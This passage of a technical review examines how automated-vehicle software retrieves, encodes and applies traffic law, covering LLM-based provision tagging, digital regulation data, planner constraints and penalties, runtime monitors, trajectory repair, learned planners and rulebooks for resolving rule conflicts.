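The team tested this on 30 written scenarios in Boston, using state and city law, the state driver's manual, twelve court cases and ten informal driving norms. The model correctly judged 82% of 76 combinations of scenario and action without the documents, and all 76 with them. For example, without the documents it answered that a vehicle could not pass a stopped school bus on the other side of a divided road. It changed its answer when given the passage in the driver's manual that allows this. The system was also right on 32 of 35 scenes from real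 camera recordings.

The perfect score probably overstates the system's ability, because the researchers found their scenarios by reading Boston's regulations and the driver's manual, which were also in the collection it searched. At least one of the expected answers is also debatable. It treats driving straight on past a T-junction as non-compliant, based on what looks like advice rather than law, a sentence in the manual reminding drivers with the right of way to check that others are yielding.

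Cai and colleagues also replaced the Boston documents with Singapore's, and the system correctly changed its answer on turning right at a red light. This is weaker evidence of adaptability than it seems, because people in Singapore drive on the left, so a right turn there crosses oncoming traffic and corresponds to a left turn in Boston.

Speed is also a problem. The system needed 2 seconds on average to give a full explanation and 0.67 seconds to give only its verdict and the rule numbers. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 28 m while waiting for the full explanation and 9 m while waiting for the shorter answer. The researchers consider these times short enough for choosing manoeuvres, a decision they say a vehicle updates about once a second, but only the shorter answer takes less than a second. When they tried the system on a real vehicle in Los Angeles, a human drove and the system had no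 control.

### Working out the requirements in advance

Retrieval from free text can also find the wrong law. A description of a work zone may bring up general speed limits and miss the special rules for work zones. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* by describing laws and scenes with the same fixed vocabulary.

They began with four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard. They split paragraphs that covered several situations, which gave 310 provisions that each describe one. They then arranged 227 features of traffic scenes in a tree, with branches for the road, its infrastructure, traffic management, the environment, objects such as other vehicles, and digital information. A T-junction, for example, is a kind of intersection, which belongs to the road branch.

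The next step is to decide which features each provision mentions as conditions. For every pair of a provision and a feature, a language model answers yes or no to whether the provision describes a scenario with that feature, which makes about 70,000 questions. Each feature has its own "anchor", a short series of numbers that in effect defines the feature in a form only the model can use. The software inserts the anchor into the prompt as if it were 20 extra words. Training adjusts these numbers, but not the model itself, until the model's answers match those of human annotators as closely as possible.

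The researchers trained the anchors on some of the provisions and tested them on the rest. Recall is the share of the correct features that the model found, and precision is the share of the features it selected that were correct. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 |
| Model retrained on annotated provisions | 0.390 | 0.873 | 0.441 |
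| Model with passages from a standard on test scenarios | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 |
| Model with a written definition of each feature | 0.918 | 0.715 | 0.764 |
| Model with a learned anchor for each feature | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 |

On its own, the model assigned far too many features to provisions. If a provision mentioned traffic lights, the model tended to add "intersection" and "crosswalk", because these usually go together in the real world. Jian and colleagues compare their score of 0.804 with 0.513 for the best conventional method. But written definitions already reach 0.764, so most of the gain seems to come from telling the model what each feature means. The anchors add a little accuracy and make the prompts much shorter.

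Once every provision has its features, retrieval needs no language model. The software retrieves a provision only if the scene contains all of the provision's features. For example, it retrieves a provision with the features "urban road" and "work zone" for a scene with an urban road, a work zone and a crosswalk, but not if the work zone is absent. The software also adds broader categories to each scene, such as "intersection" for a T-junction, so that it retrieves general rules too.

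Under this strict test, giving a provision an extra feature is a worse error than omitting one. An extra feature means the software will leave the provision out of some scenes where it applies, and nothing will alert the vehicle that a rule is missing. If a feature is omitted, the software will apply the provision too widely, which may restrict the vehicle needlessly. A precision of 0.763 means that roughly a quarter of the features the model chose were extra, so people would have to correct its choices before a vehicle could rely on them. Perception errors have a similar effect, since a vehicle that fails to recognise a work zone will not retrieve the rules for it.

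Finally, the language model classifies each retrieved provision as a command or a prohibition, based on words such as "should" or "not allowed", and extracts the behaviour it covers. The researchers tested this on 5,897 scenarios from OnSite, a Chinese collection. They cut these into 104,608 segments, which contained only 896 different combinations of features. A legal team could therefore check the requirements for every combination before the vehicle drove, which is impossible for advice that a model generates on the road.

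### What the scores measure

Jian and colleagues worked out the correct requirements for these 896 combinations by hand and compared them word by word with the model's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pipeline scored 0.733 for mandatory behaviour and 0.772 for prohibited behaviour, while the best conventional methods scored 0.364 and 0.390. The scenes' features were already labelled, so the test did not include perception.

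A score based on shared words is a poor measure of whether a requirement is legally correct. If the right answer is "do not change lanes across a solid line", then "do not change lanes across a dashed line" shares seven of its eight words and scores 0.875, although it forbids something that is usually legal and omits the actual prohibition. "Stay in lane where the marking is continuous" is correct but scores zero. The researchers also used a measure that counts pairs of neighbouring words and another that compares meaning statistically. Their pipeline came first on both, with scores between 0.59 and 0.70, but neither measure tests legal correctness. Averaging also gives an omitted duty to use headlights about the same weight as an omitted duty to give way to a pedestrian. It would be more informative to have lawyers count how many of the 896 combinations have a complete and correct set of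 requirements.

All the methods in this comparison used the same small language model, Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The fixed vocabulary helped this small model a great deal, but a larger model might need it less.

*DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on stronger models. It tested 14 models with multiple-choice questions on the traffic rules of five countries, using images from a driving simulator. GPT-5 pro did best. It scored 86.9% on questions about a single rule, 69.8% on questions that combined a fixed rule, such as a speed limit, with a rule about other road users, and 44.2% on questions where two rules conflicted. Thirty human drivers who answered a sample of the questions scored over 98%. Replacing the images with written descriptions raised GPT-5 pro's score on conflicts only to 47.4%, so perception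 was not the main difficulty. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

A small model with 8 billion parameters outperformed GPT-5 pro after it was trained on similar questions and given relevant rules in the prompt, help that GPT-5 pro did not have. The small model reached 90.3% on single rules and 60.2% on conflicts. A company might therefore do well with a small specialised model, though 60% on conflicts is far too low for a vehicle to rely on.

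### Putting the requirements on a map

Many features of a scene, such as the number of lanes, rarely change, so the legal requirements that depend on them can be stored in a map. Jian and colleagues added a layer of these requirements to OpenStreetMap, a free digital map. The layer covers more than 1,500 km of road in nine areas of China and the United States where robotaxis operate. It lists what a vehicle must and must not do on each stretch of road, so the vehicle can take these rules into account when it chooses a route. They also used the pipeline to monitor 20 automated vehicles in a field test.

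The accuracy scores are for Chinese law only. For the United States, the paper cites state driver handbooks as its source. Handbooks simplify the law and mix it with advice, so a company would have to check the American part of such a map against the statutes and local regulations. The map also needs updating whenever a city changes a speed limit or makes a street one-way, and a language model cannot detect the change until somebody publishes it.

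### Authorities that publish rules as data

Authorities could spare companies some of this work by publishing their rules in a form that software can use directly. The US Federal Highway Administration began research on a data framework for traffic regulations in 2019 and described a demonstration in *Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Operational Behavior and Traffic Regulations Information* (2021). The survey by Manas and colleagues describes how a planner could use such a database to look up the rules for the scene and remove manoeuvres that would break them, such as overtaking in a no-passing zone.

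The American project is still a long way from a national database. The October 2024 playbook by Garrett and colleagues describes how legislators, road authorities, police and developers could agree on a voluntary specification and later hand it to a standards organisation. The agency does not appear to have published a finished specification since. Even if it does, states and cities will have to enter their own rules and keep them current.

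Britain is closer to a working service, but for a narrower set of rules. Local authorities use traffic regulation orders to set speed limits, restrict parking and make streets one-way. These orders are usually paper documents. A new government service collects digital versions, and anyone can use the data for free. By December 2025 the service was in public testing, after a private trial with more than 30 organisations, according to TransportXtra's *Transforming TROs* (2025).

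Authorities do not yet have to provide this information. According to Digital Policy Alert, a section of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 that lets ministers require them to do so came into force on 15 May 2026. AppyWay, which sells software for digital orders, reported on 29 September 2026 in *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* that the detailed regulations had yet to go before Parliament. Once they pass, councils will have about 12 weeks to start publishing new orders in the digital format. The government is giving each highway authority in England £37,000 towards the cost. Causeway, another software supplier, says older orders can stay as they are until a further regulation, so for some time a street with no restriction in the data may still have one.

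The government's guidance, *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* (2025), also states that a digital order is "not a legal document" but an extract from one. If a council's data gives a speed limit of 30 mph but the signed order gives 20 mph, the order presumably prevails, and a vehicle that followed the data would be speeding. Developers will therefore still need to compare the data with the signs their vehicles detect.

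The International Organization for Standardization is working on a common approach to electronic traffic regulations, ISO 24315. Garrett and colleagues list it among the standards related to the American project. A shared format would save developers from writing a new import program for every country, but each authority would still have to supply the content. The format also would not settle what open-textured terms such as "sufficient distance" require.

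### Review, dates and tests

A rule base that combines translated statutes with published data needs legal review before a vehicle uses it. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* makes this easier by printing the original rule, a description of the scene, the code and a short explanation together. A lawyer who cannot read Prolog can check the explanation, but someone also has to check that the code matches the explanation. Omissions are harder to spot than mistakes. To find them, a reviewer has to check that each provision of the statute appears in every scene where it should.

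Every rule also needs a source, a place where it applies and a start date. When a legislature repeals a rule, the developer should add an end date and keep the old version, because anyone investigating a crash will need the rules that were in force on the day it happened. Keeping rules outside the language model makes this much simpler. *MILD* (2026), a design for software that mediates between a driver and a vehicle, stores them in a separate collection with version numbers. It argues that keeping them only in the model's parameters would make maintenance fragile and expensive.

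*DriveMCP* (2026), a paper on driver assistance, does something similar with "rulepacks" for Germany and Britain. Each contains excerpts from the traffic code, tables of signs, the units for speed and the side of the road to drive on. The units matter because software that read a German limit of 50 as miles per hour would allow 80 km/h.

After each amendment, the developer should rerun all the test cases, not just those for the amended rule. For example, if Germany wrote the courts' exception for obstacles into its rule on solid lines, the results for overtaking and giving way to oncoming traffic might change too.

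A new language model, or even another run of the old one, requires the same tests. Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke found that their system sometimes named a predicate "overtake" and sometimes "overtaking". If the vehicle's software computes only the first, a formula that uses the second may never take effect. A test in which a car overtakes without signalling would expose the fault, because the formula would fail to report the violation. Language models can help produce such tests. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (2026) uses one to group similar rules, then searches for scenes in which the driving software breaks them.

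Developers can also run the old and new rule bases on the same recorded journeys. If the two give different results for a manoeuvre that the amendment should not affect, someone has to find out why before the update reaches the vehicles.

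## Building the rules into the planner

A rule base affects how a vehicle drives only when the planner uses it. Prakken distinguishes three ways to make a machine behave lawfully. Engineers can design the vehicle so that it cannot break the law, which he calls regimentation. They can enable it to reason about the law as it drives. Or they can train it on many examples until it drives lawfully without explicit legal reasoning.

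All three approaches have weaknesses. Regimentation works only if engineers can foresee the situations the vehicle will meet. A reasoning vehicle could apply concrete rules, but Prakken doubts that it could apply a clause as general as the Dutch ban on causing danger, and he finds the court decisions too varied to guide the vehicle. Training cannot guarantee that the vehicle will obey the law, so engineers have to rely on tests.

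Prakken argues that engineers need a formal statement of the law whichever approach they choose, because the legality of a manoeuvre often depends on several rules and their order of priority. Suppose a vehicle in a motorway traffic jam picks the fastest-moving lane. Article 3 of the Dutch rules requires drivers to keep right, Article 13 lifts that duty in motorway jams, and an officer's instruction overrides both. Prakken suggests using software to rewrite such rules with every exception spelled out, as in "keep right, unless in a motorway jam or directed otherwise by an officer". Engineers can then link the vehicle's lane policy to the rewritten rule, so they can find the policy when the law changes.

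For a trained vehicle, this argument shows only that engineers need the formal law to check the result of training. That check matters because developers test vehicles with "play books" of scenarios, which contain an implicit model of traffic law. Prakken cites a warning by Leenes and Lucivero that it is hard to notice when this model is incomplete.

### Filters, constraints and penalties

Suppose an automated vehicle is travelling at 80 km/h and a sign ahead lowers the limit to 50 km/h. To slow to the new limit by the time it reaches the sign, the vehicle must start braking 75 m before it with gentle braking at 2 m/s², or 19 m before it with emergency braking at 8 m/s².

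One option is to remove unlawful manoeuvres before the planner computes any trajectory. From 75 m before the sign, a filter could delete "hold speed" and "overtake" from the list of manoeuvres and leave "slow down". This saves computing time, and the vehicle can log which rule removed which manoeuvre. But the vehicle could slow down and still pass the sign at 70 km/h. Filters are better suited to rules that forbid a whole manoeuvre, such as a ban on overtaking, than to rules that set a numerical limit.

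A hard constraint is more exact, and here would require every trajectory to stay at or below 50 km/h from the sign onwards. Esterle and colleagues explain that planners have traditionally treated speed limits and traffic lights as geometric obstacles in space and time, which leave a corridor where the vehicle may drive. This works for fixed rules but extends poorly to rules such as giving way, where the forbidden region depends on what several other road users do.

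Hard constraints can also leave the planner with no solution. If a parked van hides the sign until the vehicle is 15 m away, emergency braking from 80 km/h only slows it to 57 km/h by the time it reaches the sign. No trajectory meets the constraint, so the planner may return nothing, even though passing the sign at 57 km/h would be much better than passing it at 80. *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (2025) proposes checking whether the constraints can be met and softening them in real time if they can't. Someone still has to decide which constraints may be softened.

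With penalties, the planner always has an answer. It adds up the costs of each trajectory, such as delay, discomfort and rule violations, and picks the cheapest. The difficulty is choosing the size of the penalty. Suppose the 50 km/h stretch is 200 m long and each second of travel costs one point. Ignoring the braking phase, the stretch costs 14.4 points at 50 km/h and 9 points at 80 km/h. The planner also pays a penalty for each km/h over the limit, for each second:

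| Penalty per km/h per second | Total cost at 50 km/h | Total cost at 80 km/h | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 14.4 | 11.7 | speeding |
| 0.02 points | 14.4 | 14.4 | neither |
| 0.05 points | 14.4 | 22.5 | obeying |

A speeding penalty of 0.05 can stop working if someone later changes the penalty for delay. If they triple it to make rides quicker, the totals become 43.2 points for obeying and 40.5 for speeding, so the vehicle will speed even though nobody has changed the traffic rule. With a very high speeding penalty, the planner may brake as hard as it can when the sign appears late, even with a lorry close behind, unless the risk of a rear-end collision carries an even higher penalty.

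The planner also has to look far enough ahead. According to *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), planners that compare many sampled trajectories can handle speed limits easily by discarding or marking down the ones that are too fast. The paper also warns that a vehicle planning two seconds ahead cannot deal properly with a violation due in 2.1 seconds. At 80 km/h, a vehicle travels 44 m in two seconds. If it first considers the sign at that distance, it has to brake at 3.4 m/s², well above the gentle rate.

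### Checking and repairing a trajectory

A runtime monitor is software that checks trajectories against the rules while the vehicle is in use. It does not need access to the planner's inner workings, so it can be added to almost any design. Manas and colleagues describe systems that reject an unlawful plan or hand control to a safety supervisor, and one monitor that can trigger emergency braking.

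A monitor is useful only if it warns of a violation while the vehicle can still comply. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) defines the time-to-violation as the moment when the planned trajectory first breaks a rule, and the time-to-comply as the last moment before that when the vehicle could switch to a lawful trajectory.

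Suppose the vehicle is 100 m from the sign and plans to hold 80 km/h. The time-to-violation is 4.5 seconds. If emergency braking is acceptable, the time-to-comply is 3.7 seconds, but if the vehicle may brake only gently, it is 1.1 seconds. A monitor that triggers only half a second before the vehicle reaches the sign is too late in either case.

Lin and colleagues use the time-to-comply to repair trajectories. Their software keeps the original plan up to that moment and replaces the rest. It breaks the rule into smaller statements and uses a logic solver to find which ones must change. For example, a vehicle can comply with the speed limit either by driving at or below 50 km/h after the sign or by never passing the sign. The software then calculates which positions and speeds the vehicle can reach while complying, and searches among them for a smooth trajectory. Because the repair starts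 as late as possible, the vehicle would brake as hard as the settings permit. Engineers who want gentler braking have to include a lower braking limit when they calculate the time-to-comply.

The team compared repair with planning a new trajectory from scratch, using 150 scenarios from recorded German traffic:

| Rules broken by the original plan | Success with repair | New plan by optimisation | New plan by sampling |
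|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance and speed limit | 98.5% | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| Stopping at a stop line | 98.9% | 69.7% | 67.0% |
| Giving way at a junction | 75.0% | 33.3% | 32.4% |

Repair took 114 milliseconds on average, during which a vehicle at 80 km/h travels 2.5 m. In three scenarios that the team timed individually, the other methods took between 0.2 and 2.4 seconds. The comparison somewhat disadvantages replanning, because the optimisation method used a simplified shape for the area where paths cross and often found no solution as a result. Repair still failed in a quarter of the junction cases, and some of the recordings began in a state from which no lawful trajectory existed. Lin and colleagues therefore consider a separate fail-safe mechanism essential.

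*REDriver*, by Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), does something similar for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. It sits between the planner and the controls and calculates how close the planned trajectory comes to breaking a formal version of Chinese traffic law. If that margin falls to a set threshold, it changes whichever quantity, such as speed or position, would improve the margin most.

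Sun and colleagues replayed simulated scenarios in which Apollo usually broke the law. At the best threshold, the pass rate for the speed-limit rule rose by 44 percentage points. The results depended heavily on the threshold. At one junction with traffic lights, Apollo alone passed 18 of 100 runs, mostly because it was too hesitant at a green light. With a threshold of 0, where the software acted only when the plan already broke the rule, Apollo passed 26. With 0.9 it passed 96, but with 1.2 it passed only 24, because the software altered about 41% of trajectory updates, many of which needed no correction.

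This kind of repair takes only about two milliseconds, partly because it ignores some of the physics. In the paper's worked example, the software moves one point of the trajectory back by 7.7 m to keep the vehicle further from a junction, but leaves the next point, two seconds later, where it was. The vehicle would have to average 8.3 m/s between the two points, faster than any speed in the original plan. Sun and colleagues accept this because modelling the links between speed and position would amount to rebuilding the planner.

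None of these methods helps if the vehicle misreads the sign. If the camera reads a 50 sign as 80, the filter keeps "hold speed", the constraint permits it, the penalty is zero and the monitor detects nothing to repair. A monitor that uses the planner's description of the scene will repeat any errors in it, so it would be better to give the monitor a second source, such as a map with speed limits. When the map and the camera give different limits, driving at the lower one is usually the cautious choice, though on a fast road it could impede traffic.

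### An adviser that leaves the decision to the vehicle

The software described so far is designed to enforce the law. Prakken thinks a vehicle's behaviour should be "rule-guided" rather than "rule-governed", because a vehicle exists to get people somewhere and has to weigh the law against other considerations. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) built a system along these lines, the Rules of the Road Advisor (RoTRA), which they present in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*. RoTRA tells the vehicle which rules apply and leaves the decision to the vehicle.

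The vehicle sends RoTRA three things: whether the situation is normal or an emergency, a list of beliefs about the scene, and a list of intended actions. RoTRA compares these with 313 rules that the team wrote in Prolog after going through the 307 rules of Britain's Highway Code. A rule applies if all its conditions are in the lists. RoTRA then returns the rule's actions, each labelled "must" or "should". In the Highway Code, "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" marks advice.

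For example, Rule 226 requires drivers to use headlights when visibility is seriously reduced. They may also use fog lights but must switch them off when visibility improves. The team split this into two Prolog rules. Under the first, a vehicle that reports seriously reduced visibility receives "must" for headlights and "should" for fog lights. Under the second, a vehicle that reports clear visibility receives "must" for switching the fog lights off.

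The vehicle can also do more than the rules require. Rule 113 lets drivers leave their headlights off at night on roads with street lighting, but other drivers would find that alarming, so it would be sensible for the vehicle to keep its headlights on.

To see whether the labels matter, Collenette and colleagues simulated two simple cars on a grid. One followed all the advice. The other, which they called "morally bankrupt", obeyed only the "must" rules and otherwise drove as fast as it could. Both stopped at red lights, but the second car stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower vehicle and made a right turn in front of oncoming traffic. The team would have failed it on a driving test. The result suggests that much of what makes driving considerate comes from the advice in the Highway Code. RoTRA returns considerate driving as a "must" but doesn't define it.

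In the speed-limit example, RoTRA could return the duty to keep to 50 km/h, but the planner would still need one of the methods above to turn that duty into a trajectory and work out where to start braking. RoTRA also depends on the vehicle to report the scene correctly, and it does not check whether its recommendations conflict. Collenette and colleagues suggest that a "must" should normally take priority over a "should", and that the vehicle can choose between two conflicting "should" rules.

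The separation does have practical advantages. A developer can replace the British rules with another country's without changing the planner. An inspector can compare the advice with what the vehicle did, without seeing the company's source code. Answers took about a millisecond in the team's test.

### Planners that learn to drive

Many newer planners map sensor data directly to a trajectory, so they have no list of manoeuvres from which unlawful ones could be deleted. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes how these end-to-end planners learn by imitating recorded drivers, by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards good driving, or by both. According to the survey, their test results can be misleading because the recordings consist mostly of straight driving, where keeping the current speed is nearly always right.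 A planner that tends to keep its current speed could therefore score well and still pass a 50 km/h sign at 80 km/h.

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tests how well planners obey traffic signs in scenarios where their usual behaviour would tend to break the rule. For instance, the shortest route might lead through a no-entry sign. The tests use 34 kinds of sign on simulated roads based on maps of Moscow, and a run counts as a success if the vehicle obeys the sign and reaches its destination. Standard planners succeeded in only 2.9% to 9.0% of cases. These planners had no explicit access to the rules, so the scores show how little traffic law they had picked up indirectly rather than how well they follow a sign they know about.

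The team then tried two remedies on a learned planner, PlanT-2. One left the planner unchanged and imposed explicit constraints on its actions near a sign, such as braking hard before a stop line. The other gave it information about signs and retrained it on about 29,000 lawful trajectories from several planners with such constraints.

| Success rate by type of sign | PlanT-2 | With explicit constraints | After retraining |
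|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 5.8% | 82.6% | 57.2% |
| Speed | 29.8% | 98.0% | 96.2% |
| Obstacles and reserved lanes | 0.7% | 79.6% | 90.8% |
| Routing | 1.1% | 38.8% | 58.4% |
| All sign types | 5.9% | 67.3% | 72.3% |

Both remedies nearly solved the speed-limit scenarios. Constraints worked better for giving way, and retraining worked better where the vehicle had to find another path. When the retrained planner failed, it usually obeyed the sign but did not reach its destination. This happened in 24.7% of runs, while it broke the rule in 3.4%. When the team hid the identity of the signs, the planner's success rate on a sample of the scenarios fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, so it had learned to use the signs and not just to drive more carefully. However, the simulator supplied the sign information directly, and each scenario tested mainly one rule. A vehicle that had to read signs with a camera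 would probably do worse.

Rules can also be built into the reward used in training. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, trained a model that turns a camera image and the vehicle's state into throttle and steering commands. The model first learned to imitate an automated driver in a simulator. Then, for each image, the software tried four slightly different actions, projected each one a short way ahead and checked it against formal versions of Highway Code rules on speed, following distance and giving way. Each action scored 1 point for every applicable rule it met and −1 for every one it broke, averaged over those rules. The reward also included a small bonus for compliance and a penalty for departing from the original driver's action.

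With the best training method, the share of rule checks that the model passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6%. Compliance with some rules improved more than this average. Before the reward training, the model never slowed down when it had to give way to pedestrians, and afterwards it always did. On icy roads, its compliance with the speed rule rose from 43.6% to 100%. Dagda and colleagues say the starting figure was low because the driver the model had imitated did not always follow the rules either. Following distance hardly improved, perhaps because it depends on what the car in front does.

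The penalty for departing from the original driver raises the same problem as the penalty for delay discussed earlier. If only one rule applies, obeying it rather than breaking it adds 2.05 points to the reward. If three apply, obeying each one adds about 0.68. Closing the throttle when the original driver had it fully open subtracts 1 point, so in an extreme case copying a violation could earn a higher reward than obeying the rule.

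These results come from about 3,600 stored images, so the model's actions had no effect on what happened next. The test also used the same rule checks as the training. The check for giving way measures only whether the vehicle starts to slow down, so a model that brakes more often will tend to pass. On straight stretches, the best version braked in 38.7% of cases, compared with about 30% for versions trained with the other two methods. A test in moving traffic would show whether the model had learned to follow the law or only to drive more slowly.

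Some models also write out their reasoning. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes Nvidia's Alpamayo, a model that generates a short text explaining the causes of its decision, then a trajectory based partly on that text. In principle, software could check whether the text mentions the new speed limit. But training rewards the text and the trajectory for matching separate references, which does not guarantee that they agree with each other. The model could write that the vehicle is slowing to 50 km/h and still generate a trajectory that takes it past the sign at 60. Any legal check therefore has to cover the trajectory too.

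Several developers combine learning with explicit checks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that passes learned numerical codes between its parts but also produces a structured description of objects and roads. Waymo uses this description to validate the driving software's output on the road and to provide feedback in training. Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, treats the clear rules of the traffic code as "invariants" that every driver must comply with, but acknowledges that the code cannot settle questions such as how quickly to slow down after another car cuts in. Its *AI Alignment* describes software that proposes a broad set of possible behaviours and then ranks them. Motional, a robotaxi developer, has moved from hand-written planning rules to a learned planner that generates and ranks trajectories.

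Ranking works only if at least one of the proposals is lawful. In one of the junction scenarios that Lin and colleagues tested, a sampling planner found no lawful trajectory among its first 270 candidates and needed 5,508 to find one. The ranking is also hard to get right. Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan (2025) note in *FLoRA* that scoring rules have the advantage of being readable but are hard to write by hand, so they propose learning them instead. Rules learned from ordinary traffic may reproduce drivers' habits, including speeding.

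An explicit check covers only the rules someone has put into it. Waymo published its account of validation in the same year it recalled its vehicles for driving past stopped school buses.

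## Deciding which rule gives way when rules conflict

Even if a planner encodes every traffic rule, it can face situations where no trajectory obeys all of them. For example, an automated vehicle behind a broken-down lorry can cross a solid line, squeeze past within its lane, or wait and hold up the traffic behind it, and each option may break a rule.

When rules conflict, engineers can first check whether the law already determines which one prevails. If it does, they write that answer into the rules as an exception. They then rank the rules that can still conflict, so that the planner can pick the least serious violation.

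When the law settles a conflict between two rules, the losing rule stops applying, so nobody breaks it. In the Netherlands, for example, traffic lights take precedence over priority signs, so a driver who passes a give-way sign on a green light has done nothing wrong. If only a developer's ranking settles the conflict, the losing rule still applies and the vehicle breaks it. An engineer who used a ranking for the green light would therefore fill the vehicle's log with violations that never happened. Writing an exception with no legal basis would keep real violations out of the log.

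### Conflicts that the law settles

Dutch law contains its own priorities for many conflicts. Prakken lists those in the traffic regulation and adds two general principles that lawyers apply to legislation of any kind:

| If these conflict | This prevails | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A sign and a general traffic rule | The sign | Article 63 |
| A temporary sign and a permanent one | The temporary sign | Article 63a |
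| Several speed limits | The lowest | Article 63b |
| A traffic light and a priority sign | The light | Article 64 |
| A general rule and a more specific one | The specific rule | General principle |
| A detailed rule and the ban on causing danger | The ban | General principle that a statute outranks a regulation |

An officer's instructions override both signs and rules.

The principle that specific rules override general ones works well in the Netherlands because the drafters deliberately separated general rules from their exceptions. At a junction, drivers must give way to traffic from the right, but drivers on unpaved roads must give way to drivers on paved ones, and everyone must give way to trams. So an automated vehicle on a paved road has priority over a car coming from a dirt track on its right, but not over a tram.

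These priorities can conflict with each other. Suppose a temporary sign shows 70 km/h on a road with a permanent limit of 50. The limit would be 70 under Article 63a and 50 under Article 63b. A planner can comply with either by keeping the vehicle at 50, because, as Prakken notes, a speed limit forbids going faster and arguably doesn't entitle anyone to drive at the limit. For the same reason, slowing to 30 on ice creates no conflict between the speed limit and the ban on causing danger.

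The ban on causing danger also covers impeding traffic. A broad reading might therefore excuse a vehicle for crossing the line to get round the lorry, since waiting would block everyone behind. But Prakken treats much the same manoeuvre as illegal, so a developer should not rely on that reading without legal advice.

Sometimes none of these priorities helps. Article 54 requires drivers to give way when reversing, but it was only in 2002 that the Supreme Court ruled that this duty overrides the ordinary priority rules. Suppose an automated vehicle reverses out of a side street and another car approaches from its left. Under the ordinary rule, the other car must give way because the reversing vehicle is on its right. An engineering team that had only the legislation could therefore have programmed the vehicle to reverse into the other car's path.

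Prakken suggests using a formal version of the law to test whether the known priorities resolve every conflict. Software could search for conflicts, as the Digital Highway Code project proposes, and list the pairs of rules with no known priority between them. Lawyers would then know which court decisions to look for.

### Writing the exception into the rule

Once engineers know which rule prevails, they can add an exception to the one that gives way. In *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Manas and Paschke do this for the German rule that drivers must stop before the stop line at a red light. Drivers may have to cross that line to make way for an ambulance behind them.

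Without the exception, the rule in metric temporal logic is roughly:

G ( at junction ∧ red light ⇒ stop line just ahead ∧ stopped )

"Just ahead" means within a metre and in the same lane, and "stopped" means moving at no more than 0.1 m/s. The version with the exception adds an alternative, with ∨ standing for "or":

G ( at junction ∧ red light ⇒ ( stop line just ahead ∧ stopped ) ∨ ( priority vehicle behind ∧ past the stop line ) )

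A car that crosses the line on red now complies if a priority vehicle is behind it. Manas and Paschke tested this on a simulated scene in which a car makes way for an emergency vehicle. In an altered version, the car stayed behind the line and the emergency vehicle ran into it. They describe this second case as a violation.

But a car that stays put satisfies the formula, because an "or" is true when either side is true. The formula therefore permits the car to make way but does not require it to. To require it, an engineer would need one rule telling the car to stop at the line when no emergency vehicle needs to pass, and another telling it to make way when one does.

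The exception is also too wide because it sets no limit on how far the car may go. A car that drove straight across the junction on red would comply. The exception may be too narrow as well. Manas and Paschke define "behind" in much the same way as "just ahead", and if they use the same threshold, the ambulance has to come within a metre before the exception applies. They left out a check for a siren or blue light to keep the example short, but a real vehicle would need one.

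Checking a rule took about 2.7 seconds on average, too long for use on the road. Manas and Paschke suggest running the check for exceptions only when a priority vehicle or a pedestrian is present.

The same technique would work for the lorry. An engineer could extend "do not cross the solid line" with "unless passing an obstacle", as the German courts do, and require the vehicle to let oncoming traffic through first. But someone has to think of every exception in advance. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) estimates that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including oddities such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, and although most pairs will never conflict, nobody can examine every pair in every situation.

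### Ranking what remains

Ranking the rules lets the planner resolve even conflicts that nobody foresaw. Suppose a vehicle is going too fast to stop before an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line. If the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, the vehicle crosses, provided there is no oncoming traffic.

Censi and colleagues developed rulebooks for the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy, which used about 15 rules at the time. A rulebook is a finite set of rules, each with its own violation score, and an order of priority among them. The order can place one rule above another, rank two rules equally, or leave two rules unranked relative to each other.

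The scores have to reflect how serious a violation is, so that the planner can compare trajectories when it cannot comply. If a 45 km/h limit were scored 0 for obeying and 1 for speeding, all speeding trajectories would score the same, however large the violation. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the highest excess speed. These two scores can rank trajectories differently. Suppose one trajectory reaches 50 km/h and stays above the limit for 10 seconds, while another reaches 70 km/h and stays above it for 4 seconds. The faster trajectory is better by time alone, with 4 against 10, but the slower one is better when excess speed is included, with 50 against 100.

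To compare two trajectories *x* and *y*, the software applies one test:

*x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more badly than *y*, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* breaks less badly than *y*.

A rulebook ranks trajectories without forbidding any, so the planner always has an option, which hard constraints cannot guarantee. Choosing the highest-ranked trajectory is called minimum-violation planning.

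### Four ways past an obstacle

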